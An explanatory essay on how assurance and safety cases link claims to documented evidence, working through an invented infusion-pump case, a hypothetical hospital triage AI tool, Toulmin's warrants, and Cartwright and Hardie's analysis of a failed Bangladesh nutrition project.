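# When a claim in an assurance case needs documented evidence

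## What an assurance case is made of

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, it is called a safety case. The method developed in industries where failures can kill, such as aviation and nuclear power. It has since spread to AI systems, whose developers may also have to argue for fairness or explainability. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) argued for that extension and named the parts of such an argument. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) applies some of the same terms to a computer model of air traffic.

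Regulators have often worked from lists instead. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs but includes no explicit explanation of why meeting them makes the software safe enough. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) took that explanation to be the main thing an assurance case adds. The explanation matters more when a new system is unlike earlier ones, because regulators can then infer less from the excellent record of aircraft software under the guidelines.

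The developer of the system usually writes the case, and the reader is someone who has to make a decision about the system. For example, manufacturers write safety cases for infusion pumps, the bedside machines that feed drugs and other fluids into a patient at a controlled rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigated a run of recalls and injuries involving these pumps and found software errors, broken components, dead batteries and alarms that failed. In a draft of April 2010, and then in its final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), it recommended that manufacturers submit a safety case when they apply to sell a new pump. FDA staff read the case and decide whether the new pump is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The guidance does not require this format. The FDA thought the first attempts had not been particularly successful, according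 to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010).

A case can have several readers. Burr and Leslie mention internal red teams, who look for faults in their own organisation's system or argument, and external auditors, who review the case and report to others on whether its claims hold. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), adds members of the public about whom an AI system has made a decision. Its *Argument-based assurance cases* suggests giving them a summary and keeping the detailed version, with any commercially sensitive evidence, for assessors and auditors.

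### A small case for an infusion pump

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a new pump to hospitals. (The pump and its figures are invented.) The case starts from a top claim:

> The pump is acceptably safe for giving intravenous drugs to adults on hospital wards, when trained nurses operate it.

Half of that sentence describes the setting, which is necessary because a pump that is safe on a ward may be dangerous in an ambulance or when a patient uses it at home. The FDA therefore asks for the intended users and the conditions of use. For robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for much more, including the versions of the system and its model, the tools it can use and the acceptable level of risk.

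Nobody can test the top claim directly, so the manufacturer breaks it into property claims. A property claim is a statement that a system, or the project that built it, has some feature the argument needs. Here are two:

> The pump delivers fluid within 5% of the set rate, across its whole range of rates.

> Two practising ward nurses took part in the hazard analysis.

The accuracy claim is about the machine, while the claim about the nurses is about the stage of the project when the team listed the ways the pump could hurt someone. It belongs in the argument because many of those ways involve what users do. The FDA's examples include a user who muffles the loudspeaker and a user who bypasses the dose limits because they get in the way so often. An engineer who has never worked a night shift could easily miss both. A real case would need many more property claims than these two, covering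 contamination, electric shock, the wrong drug and other hazards.

To support the accuracy claim, the manufacturer runs tests and writes a report. The report is an evidential artefact: a document or record, such as a test report, log or impact assessment, cited in support of a claim. The case itself then needs a sentence about what the report shows, and that sentence is an evidential claim:

> In bench tests of twenty production pumps, each running for 24 hours, the flow stayed within 4% of the set rate at the lowest, a middle and the highest setting.

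The artefact and the evidential claim are easy to confuse, especially when the case gives only a file name. The artefact is a thing that a reader can open and inspect, for example by checking the date and signature, noticing that an appendix is missing, or comparing its tables with the laboratory's raw data. Only the evidential claim can be true or false, and the reader finds out which by opening the artefact. Suppose the tables cover only eighteen pumps because two stopped in mid-test and the engineers left them out. The evidential claim is then false, even though the report exists and its signatures are in order.

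One artefact can also support several claims. The same test report might contain measurements of how quickly the alarm sounds when a tube is blocked. Burr and Leslie give the example of an equality impact assessment that supports two claims about a project, and they add that the case should cite the specific sections relevant to each. If the case cites only a long report as a whole, the reader has to find those sections.

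The claim about the nurses is a propositional claim, meaning one stated without a supporting document. The manufacturer could probably find the minutes of the meetings or a sheet with the nurses' names, but so far it has provided neither.

### Why the test report is not enough

The evidential claim is about twenty pumps on a laboratory bench, while the property claim is about every pump of that design when connected to patients on wards. Someone could accept every figure in the report and still doubt the property claim, and more figures of the same kind would not resolve that doubt.

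In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave the standard description of what is missing. He imagined a person who makes an assertion and is asked by a challenger, "What have you got to go on?" The person answers with facts, which Toulmin called data and later grounds. The challenger may accept the facts but then ask, "How do you get there?" More facts would not answer this, since the same question would arise about them. The speaker has to give a rule that justifies the step from grounds of this kind to a claim of this kind, which Toulmin called a warrant. In his example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the ground is that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject.

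A warrant is general, so the Bermuda rule covers anyone else born on the island as well as Harry. For this reason, Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, insisted that a warrant is a rule of inference rather than a premise. A warrant can have exceptions, such as if Harry's parents were both foreigners or he has changed his nationality. It can also need support, which Toulmin called backing, and in Harry's case this is the British Nationality Acts.

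In the pump case, the property claim is the claim and the evidential claim is the ground. The warrant is roughly that if a sample of production pumps holds its rate on the bench at the bottom, middle and top of the range, we can infer that pumps of this design hold their rate on a ward. Stating the warrant makes it easier to challenge. The engineers may have pumped water at room temperature through short tubes, with the fluid bag level with the pump, whereas on the ward the drug is thicker, the tube is longer and the bag hangs from a pole. If those differences change the flow, the warrant fails, and the test report doesn't support the claim about wards, however carefully the engineers wrote it.

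The FDA's guidance addresses this gap, though it does not use Toulmin's word "warrant". It calls for tests that cover changes in temperature, pressure and the thickness of the fluid, and it lists nine things that a submission should include for each test of the design. Some of them, such as the method and the results, let a reader check the evidential claim. Others do not help with that check but support the warrant. These explain how the tested unit relates to the finished product, why a prototype was good enough, and how the set-up imitates clinical use.

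The step from the property claim to the top claim also needs a warrant. Delivery within 5% of the set rate is safe only if a 5% error does no harm. That may be true for one drug but not for another whose helpful and harmful doses are close together. The FDA asks manufacturers to argue this point separately, and flow tests can't settle it because they don't show how a drug affects patients. *Combining software evidence arguments and assurance* makes the general point that argument without evidence is "unfounded" and evidence without argument is "unexplained".

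Rushby calls Toulmin's influence on assurance cases unfortunate. He thinks Toulmin's model suits disputes in ethics or aesthetics, where the parties may not share any premises, but gives up the great strength of logic, the ability to check reasoning separately from subject matter. He would like every step between claims to be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true the higher one must be. A reviewer would then have something definite to check. For the pump, this would mean adding claims until no gap remained, including the claim that the team had overlooked no hazard, which is hard to establish. But Rushby accepts that the lowest steps, from evidence to claim, can only give support, not proof. Documents are used in those steps, so his disagreement with Toulmin matters less there than in the rest of the argument.

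The argumentation theorists van Eemeren, Grootendorst and Kruiger make the more practical complaint that nobody can tell grounds from warrants in real texts. Hitchcock tried to separate them in 50 arguments drawn at random from the books in a university library and had trouble with only one. His result suggests that the distinction is workable, though it is not independent, because he was defending the concept and did the sorting himself.

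### Where the argument stops

The usual instruction to authors is to keep breaking claims down until direct evidence can support them, as *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes it. But people can question the document that supplies the evidence too, so the argument doesn't necessarily end there. If someone doubts that a flow meter was accurate, the manufacturer can produce a calibration certificate. If they then doubt that the calibration laboratory was competent, there may be a certificate for that as well, but they can also question the competence of the body that issued it. Toulmin saw that a challenger might dispute the facts themselves and so force a preliminary argument about them. Warrants raise the same difficulty. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in *Introduction*, relate that Toulmin held that people must take some warrants for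 granted to avoid an infinite regress.

So at some point the reader accepts a claim as true without further support. That claim is an accepted premise for that reader, though another reader may reject it. The ICO calls such claims assumptions and describes them as claims "without further backing that are taken as self-evident or true". Every assurance case has some, and the author can choose where in the argument they fall. The hard question is which claims need no documented evidence, and for which readers. Burr and Leslie answer that it depends on the nature of the claim and on how far the reader trusts the author.

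The pump example shows that the need for documented evidence depends partly on the reader. An engineer who sat through the hazard analysis with the two nurses doesn't need the minutes, but an FDA reviewer who has never met any of them does. The nature of the claim also matters, though perhaps less than one would expect. Some materials that touch the patient have a long history of safe use and a large published literature, and the FDA lets manufacturers skip the usual tests of whether these materials harm the body. It still wants a justification, and it recommends documenting that a comparable device on the market uses the same material.

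Mistakes in either direction are harmful. If readers accept too much on the author's word, unsafe designs get through. The FDA found that some manufacturers had reported pump problems with the cause given as "unknown", and that later analysis traced many of these to design problems that could have been fixed during design. If a manufacturer had only stated that its design was sound, readers could not have told whether anyone had checked.

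If readers demand too much, the assurance case fills with unnecessary material. Rushby describes authors who add extra supporting claims "just in case", and quotes Hawkins and colleagues on the "voluminous, rambling, ad infinitum arguments" that result. The manufacturer pays to produce all this, but the reviewer's lost time may matter more. A reviewer who has to read the minutes of every meeting has less time for the test report, and may not notice that two pumps are missing from its tables.

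## The hospital triage tool used to state the rule

Burr and Leslie state their rule while working through an imaginary example, a machine learning tool for hospital triage (sorting incoming patients by urgency). The tool uses a patient's visible symptoms and physiological measurements to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate, then advises the nurse or doctor based on that risk.

The developers worry that the tool could be more accurate for some groups of patients than for others, and that its advice could sway the staff's diagnoses, so they choose health equity as the goal of the case. Their first version of the top claim is that the tool helps advance health equity, which leaves out who uses it and where. The improved version is that the tool can help advance health equity when healthcare professionals use it in a formal healthcare setting. Notes attached to the claim describe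 the algorithm and define health equity.

### The claim about the expert panel

One threat to that goal is diagnostic access bias, which arises when distance, time or money gives some people less access to healthcare than others. Suppose people in a poor district rarely see a doctor. Their illnesses then go missing from the hospital's records, and a tool that learns from those records may underestimate how ill such patients are. The developers decide to consult clinical experts and social care workers who know the site where the data came from. They then add a property claim to the case, which runs roughly as follows:

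> We asked a panel of experts to check our dataset independently before we built the model, to minimize the effect of bias.

Burr and Leslie think a convincing case may need this claim, but they don't think it can justify the goal alone. It needs evidence and other claims, such as claims about which kinds of bias the panel looked for.

They don't explain why this claim in particular needs evidence, but two reasons are clear. As with the nurses in the pump case, an outsider has no other way to learn whether the consultation happened, and the developers gain if the reader believes them. The sentence also combines several claims. Minutes could show that the panel met, and declarations of interest could help to show that its members were independent. Neither would show that little bias remained in the data. To support that, the developers might compare the records with the population that the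 hospital serves. An author who asks whether the whole claim needs an artefact will get a muddled answer, so it is better to split the claim first.

For some claims the right document may already exist. The equality impact assessment that supports two claims in the example is a study of how the project could affect different groups of people, which the developers carried out at the start. Suppose (the details are invented) that section 2 of the assessment lists the groups that the tool might serve badly, and section 5 records meetings with them. The case could then use it like this:

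| Property claim | Evidential claim |
|---|---|
| The team identified the patient groups that the tool might serve badly. | Section 2 lists six groups, with a reason for each. |
| The team consulted those groups about what health equity should mean. | Section 5 records four meetings and the changes that followed. |

A reader can accept the first row and reject the second, for example if nobody from two of the six groups came to a meeting. Using one document for two claims saves work, and Burr and Leslie suggest that regulators could encourage or require the activities that produce such documents. But an assessment from the start of a project can't show how the finished tool treats anyone, and a reader who finds the assessment careless has reason to doubt both claims.

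### The rule and its two exemptions

Section 4.3.3 of the 2021 preprint states the rule. Once the developers have their property claims, they must link "some of these claims" to evidential artefacts. Whether a claim needs an artefact depends first on the nature of the claim. Burr and Leslie quote Cartwright and Hardie's *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), a guide to choosing public policies: "Some claims are self-evident or already well established." People are justified in believing such claims without further backing, so an artefact may be unnecessary. For other claims, the author has to cite an artefact and add an evidential claim that describes it.

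Whether a claim needs documents also depends on the audience. A reviewer who trusts the party responsible for the case "may be willing to accept a propositional claim as evidence", and so may not demand documents.

Only one of these two exemptions depends on who makes the claim. A self-evident claim needs no documented evidence, and the evidence for a well-established one is already in textbooks or journals. But when a reader accepts a claim because they trust the author, the author's word is the evidence, and the reader would have less reason to believe the same claim from a stranger.

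The wording about trust also describes what a reviewer may do, but not when a reviewer should do it. A story in *Pouring Your First Cup of TEA*, a later training module from the Alan Turing Institute, shows the difference. Burr and Leslie also wrote their article at the institute, which is the UK's national centre for data science and AI. In the story, a customer buys a car after a sales advisor praises its reliability. The engine gives trouble within a week, the advisor is reassuring, and the customer takes a replacement, which develops the same fault. Both times, the customer was willing to accept the advisor's claim but should not have.

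Burr and Leslie changed the passage slightly for the version published in *AI and Ethics* in 2022. They had told authors to link "some of these claims" to documents in the preprint, and they replaced this phrase with "the claims". They also cut a sentence on how trust may affect whether a reader accepts a claim without evidence. They kept the trusting reviewer and the quotation from Cartwright and Hardie. The journal version is a little stricter in tone but has the same two exemptions.

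### Which reader asks for more?

Both versions illustrate the trusting reviewer with the bracketed phrase "an external auditor versus an internal red team", but Burr and Leslie don't say which of the two is the trusting one.

Most people would probably take it to be the red team, whose members work for the same organisation as the developers and may know them personally. *Auditing LLMs*, a paper on large language models, defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence. An auditor who took the developers' word would therefore be skipping most of the job.

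The word order suggests the opposite reading. The sentence mentions accepting a claim before it mentions demanding documents, and it mentions the auditor before the red team, so matching the pairs in order gives a trusting auditor and a suspicious red team. That reading isn't absurd, because a red team's job is to assume that something is wrong. Elsewhere in the article, Burr and Leslie describe both red teams and auditors as people who critically scrutinise the evidence and assumptions in a case.

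The sentence is about trust, so it probably means that a red team needs fewer documents because colleagues tend to trust each other more. But a red team may also need fewer because it has better access, and this could be true even if it is more suspicious than an auditor. Its members can often open the triage dataset, rerun a test, or call one of the experts to ask what the panel concluded. An auditor may see only what the developers hand over, so the case has to contain the evidence or point to it.

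### Tests borrowed from the courtroom

Burr and Leslie ask what should count as evidence. They compare an assurance case to a case argued before a judge or jury, and borrow three tests from the law: relevance, materiality and admissibility.

Evidence is relevant if it bears on the claim. The triage tool's average accuracy over all patients has little relevance to a claim that it works equally well for rich and poor patients, because a high average can hide low accuracy for a small group.

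A fact is material if it can affect the decision. If both sides accept some fact about a breach of contract, it may be relevant, but it isn't material to the court's decision. This test gives weaker support than it seems to for leaving undisputed claims without artefacts. In court the two sides are opponents, and each would usually dispute a fact if it could gain by doing so. But the developers and the reviewer of a triage tool may agree on something only because neither has thought about it, and the patients who would have objected may never see the case.

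Rules of admissibility exclude some evidence even when it is relevant and material. The article's example is hearsay, which is roughly a report in court of what someone said elsewhere. Without a supporting document, the panel claim looks a lot like hearsay, because the developers are passing on what the experts concluded and the reader can't question the experts. A trusting reviewer may accept the claim even though a court might refuse to hear it. Burr and Leslie don't propose an equivalent of the hearsay rule for assurance cases.

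They also want reviewers to judge evidence at three levels. Suppose the experts on the triage panel have signed a report:

- At the lowest level, the reviewer asks about its probative value, meaning how far it helps to prove the particular property claim. The report has some.
- Next, the reviewer asks whether the evidence for that claim is sufficient. The report alone might not be, but the report with a statistical check of the data might.
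- Finally, the reviewer asks whether the whole case is sufficient for the top claim. Even with excellent evidence about the dataset, it could fail because nobody checked whether nurses can challenge the tool's advice.

A gap at one level may or may not matter at the next, so a reviewer can't tell how much a missing document matters by looking at only one claim.

### What the recipient decides

Burr and Leslie say that whether something counts as evidence depends on whether the recipient judges that it supports "a process of reasonable inference". If the recipient's judgement is what counts, a careless reviewer can turn a bare statement into evidence by accepting it, but if the inference has to be reasonable, something besides the reviewer's opinion decides the matter. To give both sides common ground, they ask that the top claim rest on a value that everyone can accept, such as human dignity.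 That would help with a dispute over goals, but two people who both care about health equity can still disagree about whether the panel's minutes are enough.

They conclude that there is "no general answer" about specific artefacts and claims. Instead they want readers to question a case actively, an idea they take from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. This is a practical problem for the developers of the triage tool, who have to write the case before they know how the reviewer will judge it. They don't know how well established a claim must be, or among whom, before they can leave out the evidence. They also don't know what should make a reviewer trust them. And if the auditor rejects a claim that the red team accepted, the rule doesn't settle which of them was right.

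*Developing Trustworthy Assurance*, the Alan Turing Institute's later report on digital mental health, includes templates for arguments about fairness and explainability. The institute deliberately named no artefacts in them, because prescribing evidence is too difficult without details of the intended use, the AI technique and the audience, and because it thought developers and regulators should be free to choose as standards develop. These are good reasons not to prescribe a particular kind of document, since a triage tool and a therapy chatbot need different tests, but they are weaker reasons for having no general view about when a claim needs any document at all.

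### Five claims about the tool

The rule becomes clearer when applied to particular claims. Here are five that the developers of the triage tool might make.

| Claim | Can it stand alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If the tool predicts that a patient will deteriorate and the patient doesn't, that is a false positive. | Yes | It is true by definition. |
| Medical records can leave out people who have trouble getting to a doctor. | Yes, for most readers | It is well established, and a doubter can look up published research. |
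| The tool shows its advice to the nurse on screen. | Yes, for a reader who can try the tool | The reader can look. |
| Independent experts checked the dataset for bias. | Not for an outsider | Only the people involved know whether it happened. |
| The tool is as accurate for patients from poor districts as for other patients. | No | Nobody can know this without measuring it. |

The claims that can stand alone do little to show that this tool is fair. The Alan Turing Institute's training module similarly lists several kinds of proposition, including definitions ("All bachelors are unmarried"), mathematical truths and facts that hold under certain conditions, such as the boiling point of water. But most claims in an assurance case, according to the institute, are of another kind, empirical claims that someone could contest. If so, the exemption for self-evident claims is safe but won't save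 authors much work.

Trust helps with the panel claim more than with the accuracy claim. If the developers organised the panel, they know whether it met, and a reader who thinks they are honest has some reason to believe them. But even honest developers don't know whether the accuracy claim is true if they haven't compared the groups. If they have compared them, results exist, and citing them should usually take little effort. Requesting the artefact is therefore partly a way to find out whether the developers had any grounds for the claim.

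In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) discuss a real design, a tool that predicts high blood pressure in people with Type 2 diabetes. They want evidence for both sorts of claim, but it can take different forms. Transcripts or logs of meetings may be enough to show that a suitably diverse team took part in the design. For a claim that the tool satisfies a statistical measure of fairness, they suggest calculated measures of accuracy.

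### How the institute's platform treats property claims

The method now has its own software, the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform, on which teams build and share assurance cases. Its documentation is stricter than the 2021 rule. The platform's draft standard, *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform Standard* (2024), defines evidence as an artefact, so a trusted author's bare statement would not qualify. *Reflection*, part of the platform's course, teaches beginners to break a broad claim into specific ones and then provide evidence for each.

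The TEA Platform's *Element Types Guide* also treats self-evident claims differently. It says a property claim must be something that evidence could show to be true or false, and a claim that could not conceivably be wrong is "not a useful property claim". The definition of a false positive would therefore not count as a property claim, so it would not be an exception to the need for evidence. The guide tells authors to link property claims directly to supporting evidence and makes no exception for trusting readers.

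The legal tests have changed too. The Alan Turing Institute's *Components of an Assurance Case*, an early version of the guidance, lists admissibility, relevance and reliability, while the TEA Platform glossary lists relevance, reliability and sufficiency. Neither list includes materiality, the test under which undisputed facts need no proof.

Authors can still leave a statement unsupported, but they have to label it as an assumption. The TEA Platform guide uses that term, much as the ICO does, for a condition that the author takes to be true without direct evidence. It lets authors attach assumptions to the claims that depend on them. This is better than leaving an unlabelled statement among the other claims, because a reviewer can easily see what the author has not tried to prove.

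However, one of the guide's examples of an assumption is that the training data have the same distribution as the data the system will process in use. For the triage tool, this would mean that the patients in the records resemble the patients it will be used on. That is close to what the developers asked the expert panel to check. They could drop the panel, write down the assumption, and no longer have to give the reader a document. The guide recommends assumptions for preconditions, outside dependencies and simplifications, and a determined author could fit many claims under one of those headings.

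## The Bangladesh nutrition project and Cartwright and Hardie's account of evidence

The Cartwright and Hardie book that Burr and Leslie quote is about a rather different problem. A policymaker often knows that a policy worked in one place and has to decide whether it will work in another. Cartwright and Hardie wanted to explain what would make the earlier success evidence about the new place. One of their main examples is a nutrition project in Bangladesh that copied a successful one in India.

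The Indian project, in the state of Tamil Nadu, combined food for children with health care and, above all, lessons for pregnant women on how to feed their children better. Cartwright gives the figures in *Evidence*, a collection that reprints a chapter of the book. The project covered the rural parts of the districts with the worst nutrition, about half the state, where some 9 million people lived. Malnutrition fell significantly, and the World Bank's evaluators attributed between a half and three quarters of the fall to this project and other nutrition programmes in the same areas. *What works and what really works* also treats the project as a success, and criticises the Indian government for sidelining it in favour of a much less cost-effective scheme.

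The World Bank then funded a similar project in Bangladesh. After six years, Save the Children UK found that malnutrition was as common in the project's areas as outside them. Carers in those areas did know more about how to look after children, so the lessons had some effect.

### What happened to the food

Cartwright gives two main reasons. The project's food was meant to supplement the child's meals, but families often used it to replace them and gave the child's usual share to someone else. The project also taught the wrong people. In rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and where a mother lived with her mother-in-law, the mother-in-law ran the women's side of the household. Howard White, who studied the project, called this the mother-in-law factor. In the more conservative parts of the country, women who lived with their mothers-in-law were also less likely to take part.

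These explanations are plausible, but they were made in hindsight, and Cartwright doesn't say how much of the failure each one accounts for. White describes the women who lived with their mothers-in-law as a sizeable minority, so the influence of mothers-in-law can't explain why the project did so little for everyone else. The shopping and the diverted food probably mattered in more homes.

Cartwright thinks the two countries may still have shared a principle. The principle is that knowledge about nutrition helps a child if it reaches someone who gives the child extra food, controls what food the family buys and how they share it, and puts the child's interests first. Mothers in Tamil Nadu seem to have fitted that description, but many in Bangladesh didn't. A better copy of the project might therefore have taught whoever controlled the food. In parts of Africa, that could be an elder sister.

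White learned about the role of mothers-in-law by reading anthropologists, so at least some of the missing information was already in print, though people who evaluate nutrition projects may not usually read anthropology. Another study of Tamil Nadu, however careful, would not have provided that information.

### Why a fact needs an argument

Cartwright and Hardie ask the reader to imagine an encyclopedia that contains every fact in the world. A policymaker using it would still have to work out which facts bear on the decision. They argue that a fact bears on a conclusion because an argument connects the two. Evidence is therefore a relation between a claim, a hypothesis and a good argument. It makes no sense to ask whether the Tamil Nadu results are evidence for success in Bangladesh until someone has given the argument that connects them.

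Their definition, which they call Assumption 1, says that a well-established empirical claim is evidence for a hypothesis exactly when it can serve as a premise in a good argument for that hypothesis or supports such a premise, directly or through a chain of other claims. A good argument has trustworthy premises that together imply the conclusion or at least make it likely.

Cartwright and Hardie illustrate their definition of evidence with a detective novel by Freeman Wills Crofts. Inspector French believes that a man called Carey murdered a man called Ackerly. French has identified a motive, an opportunity and a method, and has timed the distances that Carey would have had to cover. The motive depends on Carey having committed fraud, and the main sign of the fraud is that Carey apparently killed himself when it was about to come out. Then French learns that someone murdered Carey. The distances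 and times are still accurate, but they no longer count against Carey because the argument that used them no longer holds.

Cartwright and Hardie suggest drawing a pyramid to keep track of such arguments. The conclusion goes in a box at the top, its premises go in the row below, and the premises supporting those go in the row below that. If the person making the argument sees that it needs another premise but doesn't know what it is, they leave a box blank for it. A premise that needs no further support is drawn with roots going into the ground. The more boxes are blank or have neither roots nor premises beneath them, the less confident we should be in the conclusion.

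The claim that the infusion pump delivers fluid accurately on a ward would have at least two boxes under it. One would hold the evidential claim about the bench tests. The other would hold the claim that conditions on the bench were close enough to those on the ward, which would have no support unless someone had compared them. An author who draws the pyramid can see this gap at once, whereas in a long written case the thick test report may distract from it.

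Cartwright and Hardie point out a weakness in the drawing. If someone erases the middle one of three premises, the top box still looks well supported by the other two, even though the argument is now incomplete and gives it no support. Another weakness, which they don't discuss, is that a blank box only records a gap somebody has noticed. Nobody planning the Bangladesh project would have left a blank for mothers-in-law without first suspecting that mothers might not control the food.

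### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

For policies, Cartwright and Hardie fill in the pyramid's top rows with what they call the Effectiveness Argument:

1. The policy worked there.
2. It can play the same causal role here as it did there.
3. The other things it needs in order to work are in place here, for at least some people.

Therefore the policy will work here.

They call the other things support factors. Smaller classes can improve children's reading, for example, but when California cut class sizes, it did not have enough good teachers for the additional classes.

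A little algebra shows why a good study of one place can't supply the premises about another. Suppose that a child's health depends on four terms:

> health = a₁ + a₂ × (health at the start) + a₃ × b × x + a₄ × z

Here x is 1 if the mother attended the lessons and 0 if she didn't, b stands for the support factors in that household, and z for every other influence on the child. The a's are constants. Now suppose that researchers choose at random which mothers attend, and compare the average health of the two groups of children. In an ideal trial, randomisation gives both groups the same average starting health, the same support factors and the same other influences. Those terms cancel in the subtraction, which leaves:

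> effect of the lessons = a₃ × (average of b)

So the trial measures an average over the support factors of the households in the study. As an invented example, let b be 1 in a household that can get enough of the right food and 0 in one that can't, and suppose the lessons add one kilogram to a child's weight only when b is 1. If 60% of households in the study can get the food, the trial will find an average gain of 0.6 kg. In a region where only 5% can, the same lessons will produce an average gain of 0.05 kg, which a survey could easily miss, even though the trial's report was correct. If the lessons go to someone who has no say over the food, x drops out of the equation and the lessons have no effect, whatever the value of b.

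Here is the Bangladesh project in the same form, going by Cartwright's account.

| Premise | Its support |
|---|---|
| The project worked in Tamil Nadu. | Strong: the World Bank had evaluated it. |
| Teaching mothers can play the same causal role in Bangladesh. | Little beyond the success in India. Many mothers turned out not to control the food. |
| The support factors are in place in Bangladesh. | Partial: the project supplied food, but families often used it to replace the child's usual meals. |

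The planners had considered the support factors, since they knew that lessons are useless to a family with nothing to eat. But they had no good reason to think that the food would add to what families already ate. Cartwright says that they relied on simple induction, reasoning that the project would work in Bangladesh because it had worked in India.

Official guidance on evidence encourages this kind of mistake. Cartwright and Hardie complain that the usual schemes for ranking evidence grade how trustworthy a study is but give little help in judging whether it is relevant to the reader's own situation. The US Department of Education tells schools to look for trials in settings similar to theirs, without explaining which similarities matter. Cartwright (2009), in an article also called *Evidence-based policy*, had already advised planners to write out causal scenarios of what will happen when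 they carry out a policy. A planner who did this for the Bangladesh project would have had to identify who buys the rice.

The Effectiveness Argument has a very weak conclusion. "Works" means only that the policy helps at least some people, and it may do nothing for others or even harm them. The Bangladesh project may have worked in that sense, because an average effect of zero doesn't show that no child benefited. Cartwright and Hardie chose the weak conclusion because any stronger prediction needs the same premises and others. Readers of an assurance case nearly always want a stronger conclusion, since a pump that delivers the right dose to only some patients isn't acceptably safe.

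### Four kinds of premise that can stand on their own

Cartwright and Hardie count a premise as well grounded if it is self-evident, already well established, checkable just by looking, or vouched for by a reliable expert. They give the example of a plan to put security cameras in a car park. The planner doesn't need a study to show that the car park has an eight-foot wall around it, or that most car thieves can't jump over such a wall. The planner can ask a lawyer whether a court will admit the footage.

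The sentence that Burr and Leslie quote comes from a summary near the end of the chapter and mentions only self-evident and well-established claims. Almost immediately afterwards, Cartwright and Hardie warn: "Policy effectiveness predictions are not like that. They need support." The top claim of an assurance case is much like these predictions, because it is about how a system will behave in a particular setting. The exemption can therefore apply only to premises lower down, and for each of the four kinds, it is sometimes hard to tell whether a premise qualifies.

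A claim is self-evident if anyone who understands it can see that it is true, such as the claim that a pump with a flat battery and no other source of power will stop. The claim that a nurse who hears an alarm will respond to it isn't self-evident, though it seems almost as obvious, because it is about how people behave and can be false on a busy night. The Bangladesh planners probably relied on similar common sense when they assumed that mothers who received food and knew more about nutrition would have better-fed children. If it is easy to describe a situation in which a claim would be false, the claim isn't self-evident.

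It is already well established that syrup flows more slowly than water through the same tube under the same pressure, so the pump's manufacturer needn't prove it. Suppose that several published studies have found the hospital triage tool accurate in large city hospitals. That finding may be well established too, but the claim that the tool will be accurate for a small rural hospital's patients is a separate one. The author can cite the studies for the claim about city hospitals but must find further support for the claim about the rural hospital.

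A reviewer with a pump on the desk can see that the stop button is on the front. Watching an engineer pinch the tube and hearing the alarm go off is less conclusive, because the reviewer has observed one pump responding once, and the case needs a claim about every pump of that design. If only the engineer saw the alarm work, the reviewer is also relying on the engineer's word.

An expert can vouch for a claim if they are reliable about that particular claim. A pharmacologist can tell the manufacturer whether a 5% error in the dose of a certain drug would harm anyone. Cartwright and Hardie would also accept the word of an organisation that vets studies, such as the Campbell Collaboration, that a policy worked somewhere. But if nobody has compared the triage tool's accuracy for poor and rich patients, a senior doctor can't know any better than the developers whether it is equally accurate for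 both.

In all four hard cases, the claim resembles one that can stand alone but also covers something further, such as more pumps, other hospitals or what people will do. Splitting the claim often helps, as with the triage tool's expert panel.

### Nine true premises and one false one

Cartwright and Hardie write that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link. If an argument needs ten premises and one is known to be false, it gives its conclusion no support. The nine true premises don't make the conclusion 90% probable. The conclusion might still be true, but anyone who believes it needs some other reason.

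Usually people know only that a premise might be false. Suppose that each of the ten premises has a probability of 0.95 and that they are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the chances of the others. The probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The comparison with a chain therefore understates the problem a little, because the whole argument is much weaker than its weakest premise. For the probability that all ten are true to reach 0.95, each would need a probability of about 0.995.

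Real premises are seldom independent. If the same careless team established all ten, the premises may tend to be false together. Depending on how they are related, the probability that all ten are true could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. The conclusion of a valid argument can also be true when a premise is false, so the probability that all the premises are true is a minimum for the probability of the conclusion. A true conclusion with a false premise is less likely in the Effectiveness Argument, because a policy that can't play its causal role, or that lacks its support factors, won't work.

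The arithmetic also shows why an author should spend effort on the weakest premise. Ten independent premises, nine at 0.99 and one at 0.5, have a joint probability of about 0.46. Making the nine strong premises completely certain raises this only to 0.50, while raising the weak one to 0.9 brings it to about 0.82. Yet the strong premises are often the easiest to document, so an assurance case can grow by hundreds of pages without adding support for its weakest premise.

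A second argument for the same conclusion helps more than adding detail to the first. If two arguments each have a 0.6 chance of having only true premises, and they don't share a doubtful premise, there is a 0.84 chance that at least one of them has only true premises. Cartwright and Hardie accept combining arguments this way if the author makes clear that they are doing so.

### Does evidence depend on the reader?

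Burr and Leslie borrow from a theory that conflicts with their own in one respect. They say that whether something counts as evidence depends partly on whether the recipient judges it to be evidence. But Cartwright (2013), in *Evidence, Argument and Prediction*, holds that evidence "has nothing to do with belief", so a reviewer's opinion can't change whether one fact supports another.

This later paper is also stricter than the book in other ways. In the paper, an argument's premises must be true, rather than just trustworthy as in the book, and the conclusion must follow from them with certainty. Cartwright does not count a claim as evidence until someone has laid out the argument. Similarly, Rushby would like the steps between claims in an assurance case to be deductive. The book is closer to Burr and Leslie, since it describes evidence as something that helps justify a person's confidence.

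Much of the conflict disappears if we separate whether a claim is evidence from whether a given reader has good reason to accept it as evidence. The red team and the auditor can reasonably disagree about acceptance, because one of them may have seen the triage data and the other may not. But if they disagree about whether the data support the claim of fairness, they can't both be right. Trust and documents affect what a reader has reason to accept, but they don't make a bad argument good, and a claim doesn't become evidence because a reviewer accepts it without scrutiny. Cartwright's account is compatible with this distinction, since she allows that probabilities may help people estimate whether one claim is evidence for another.

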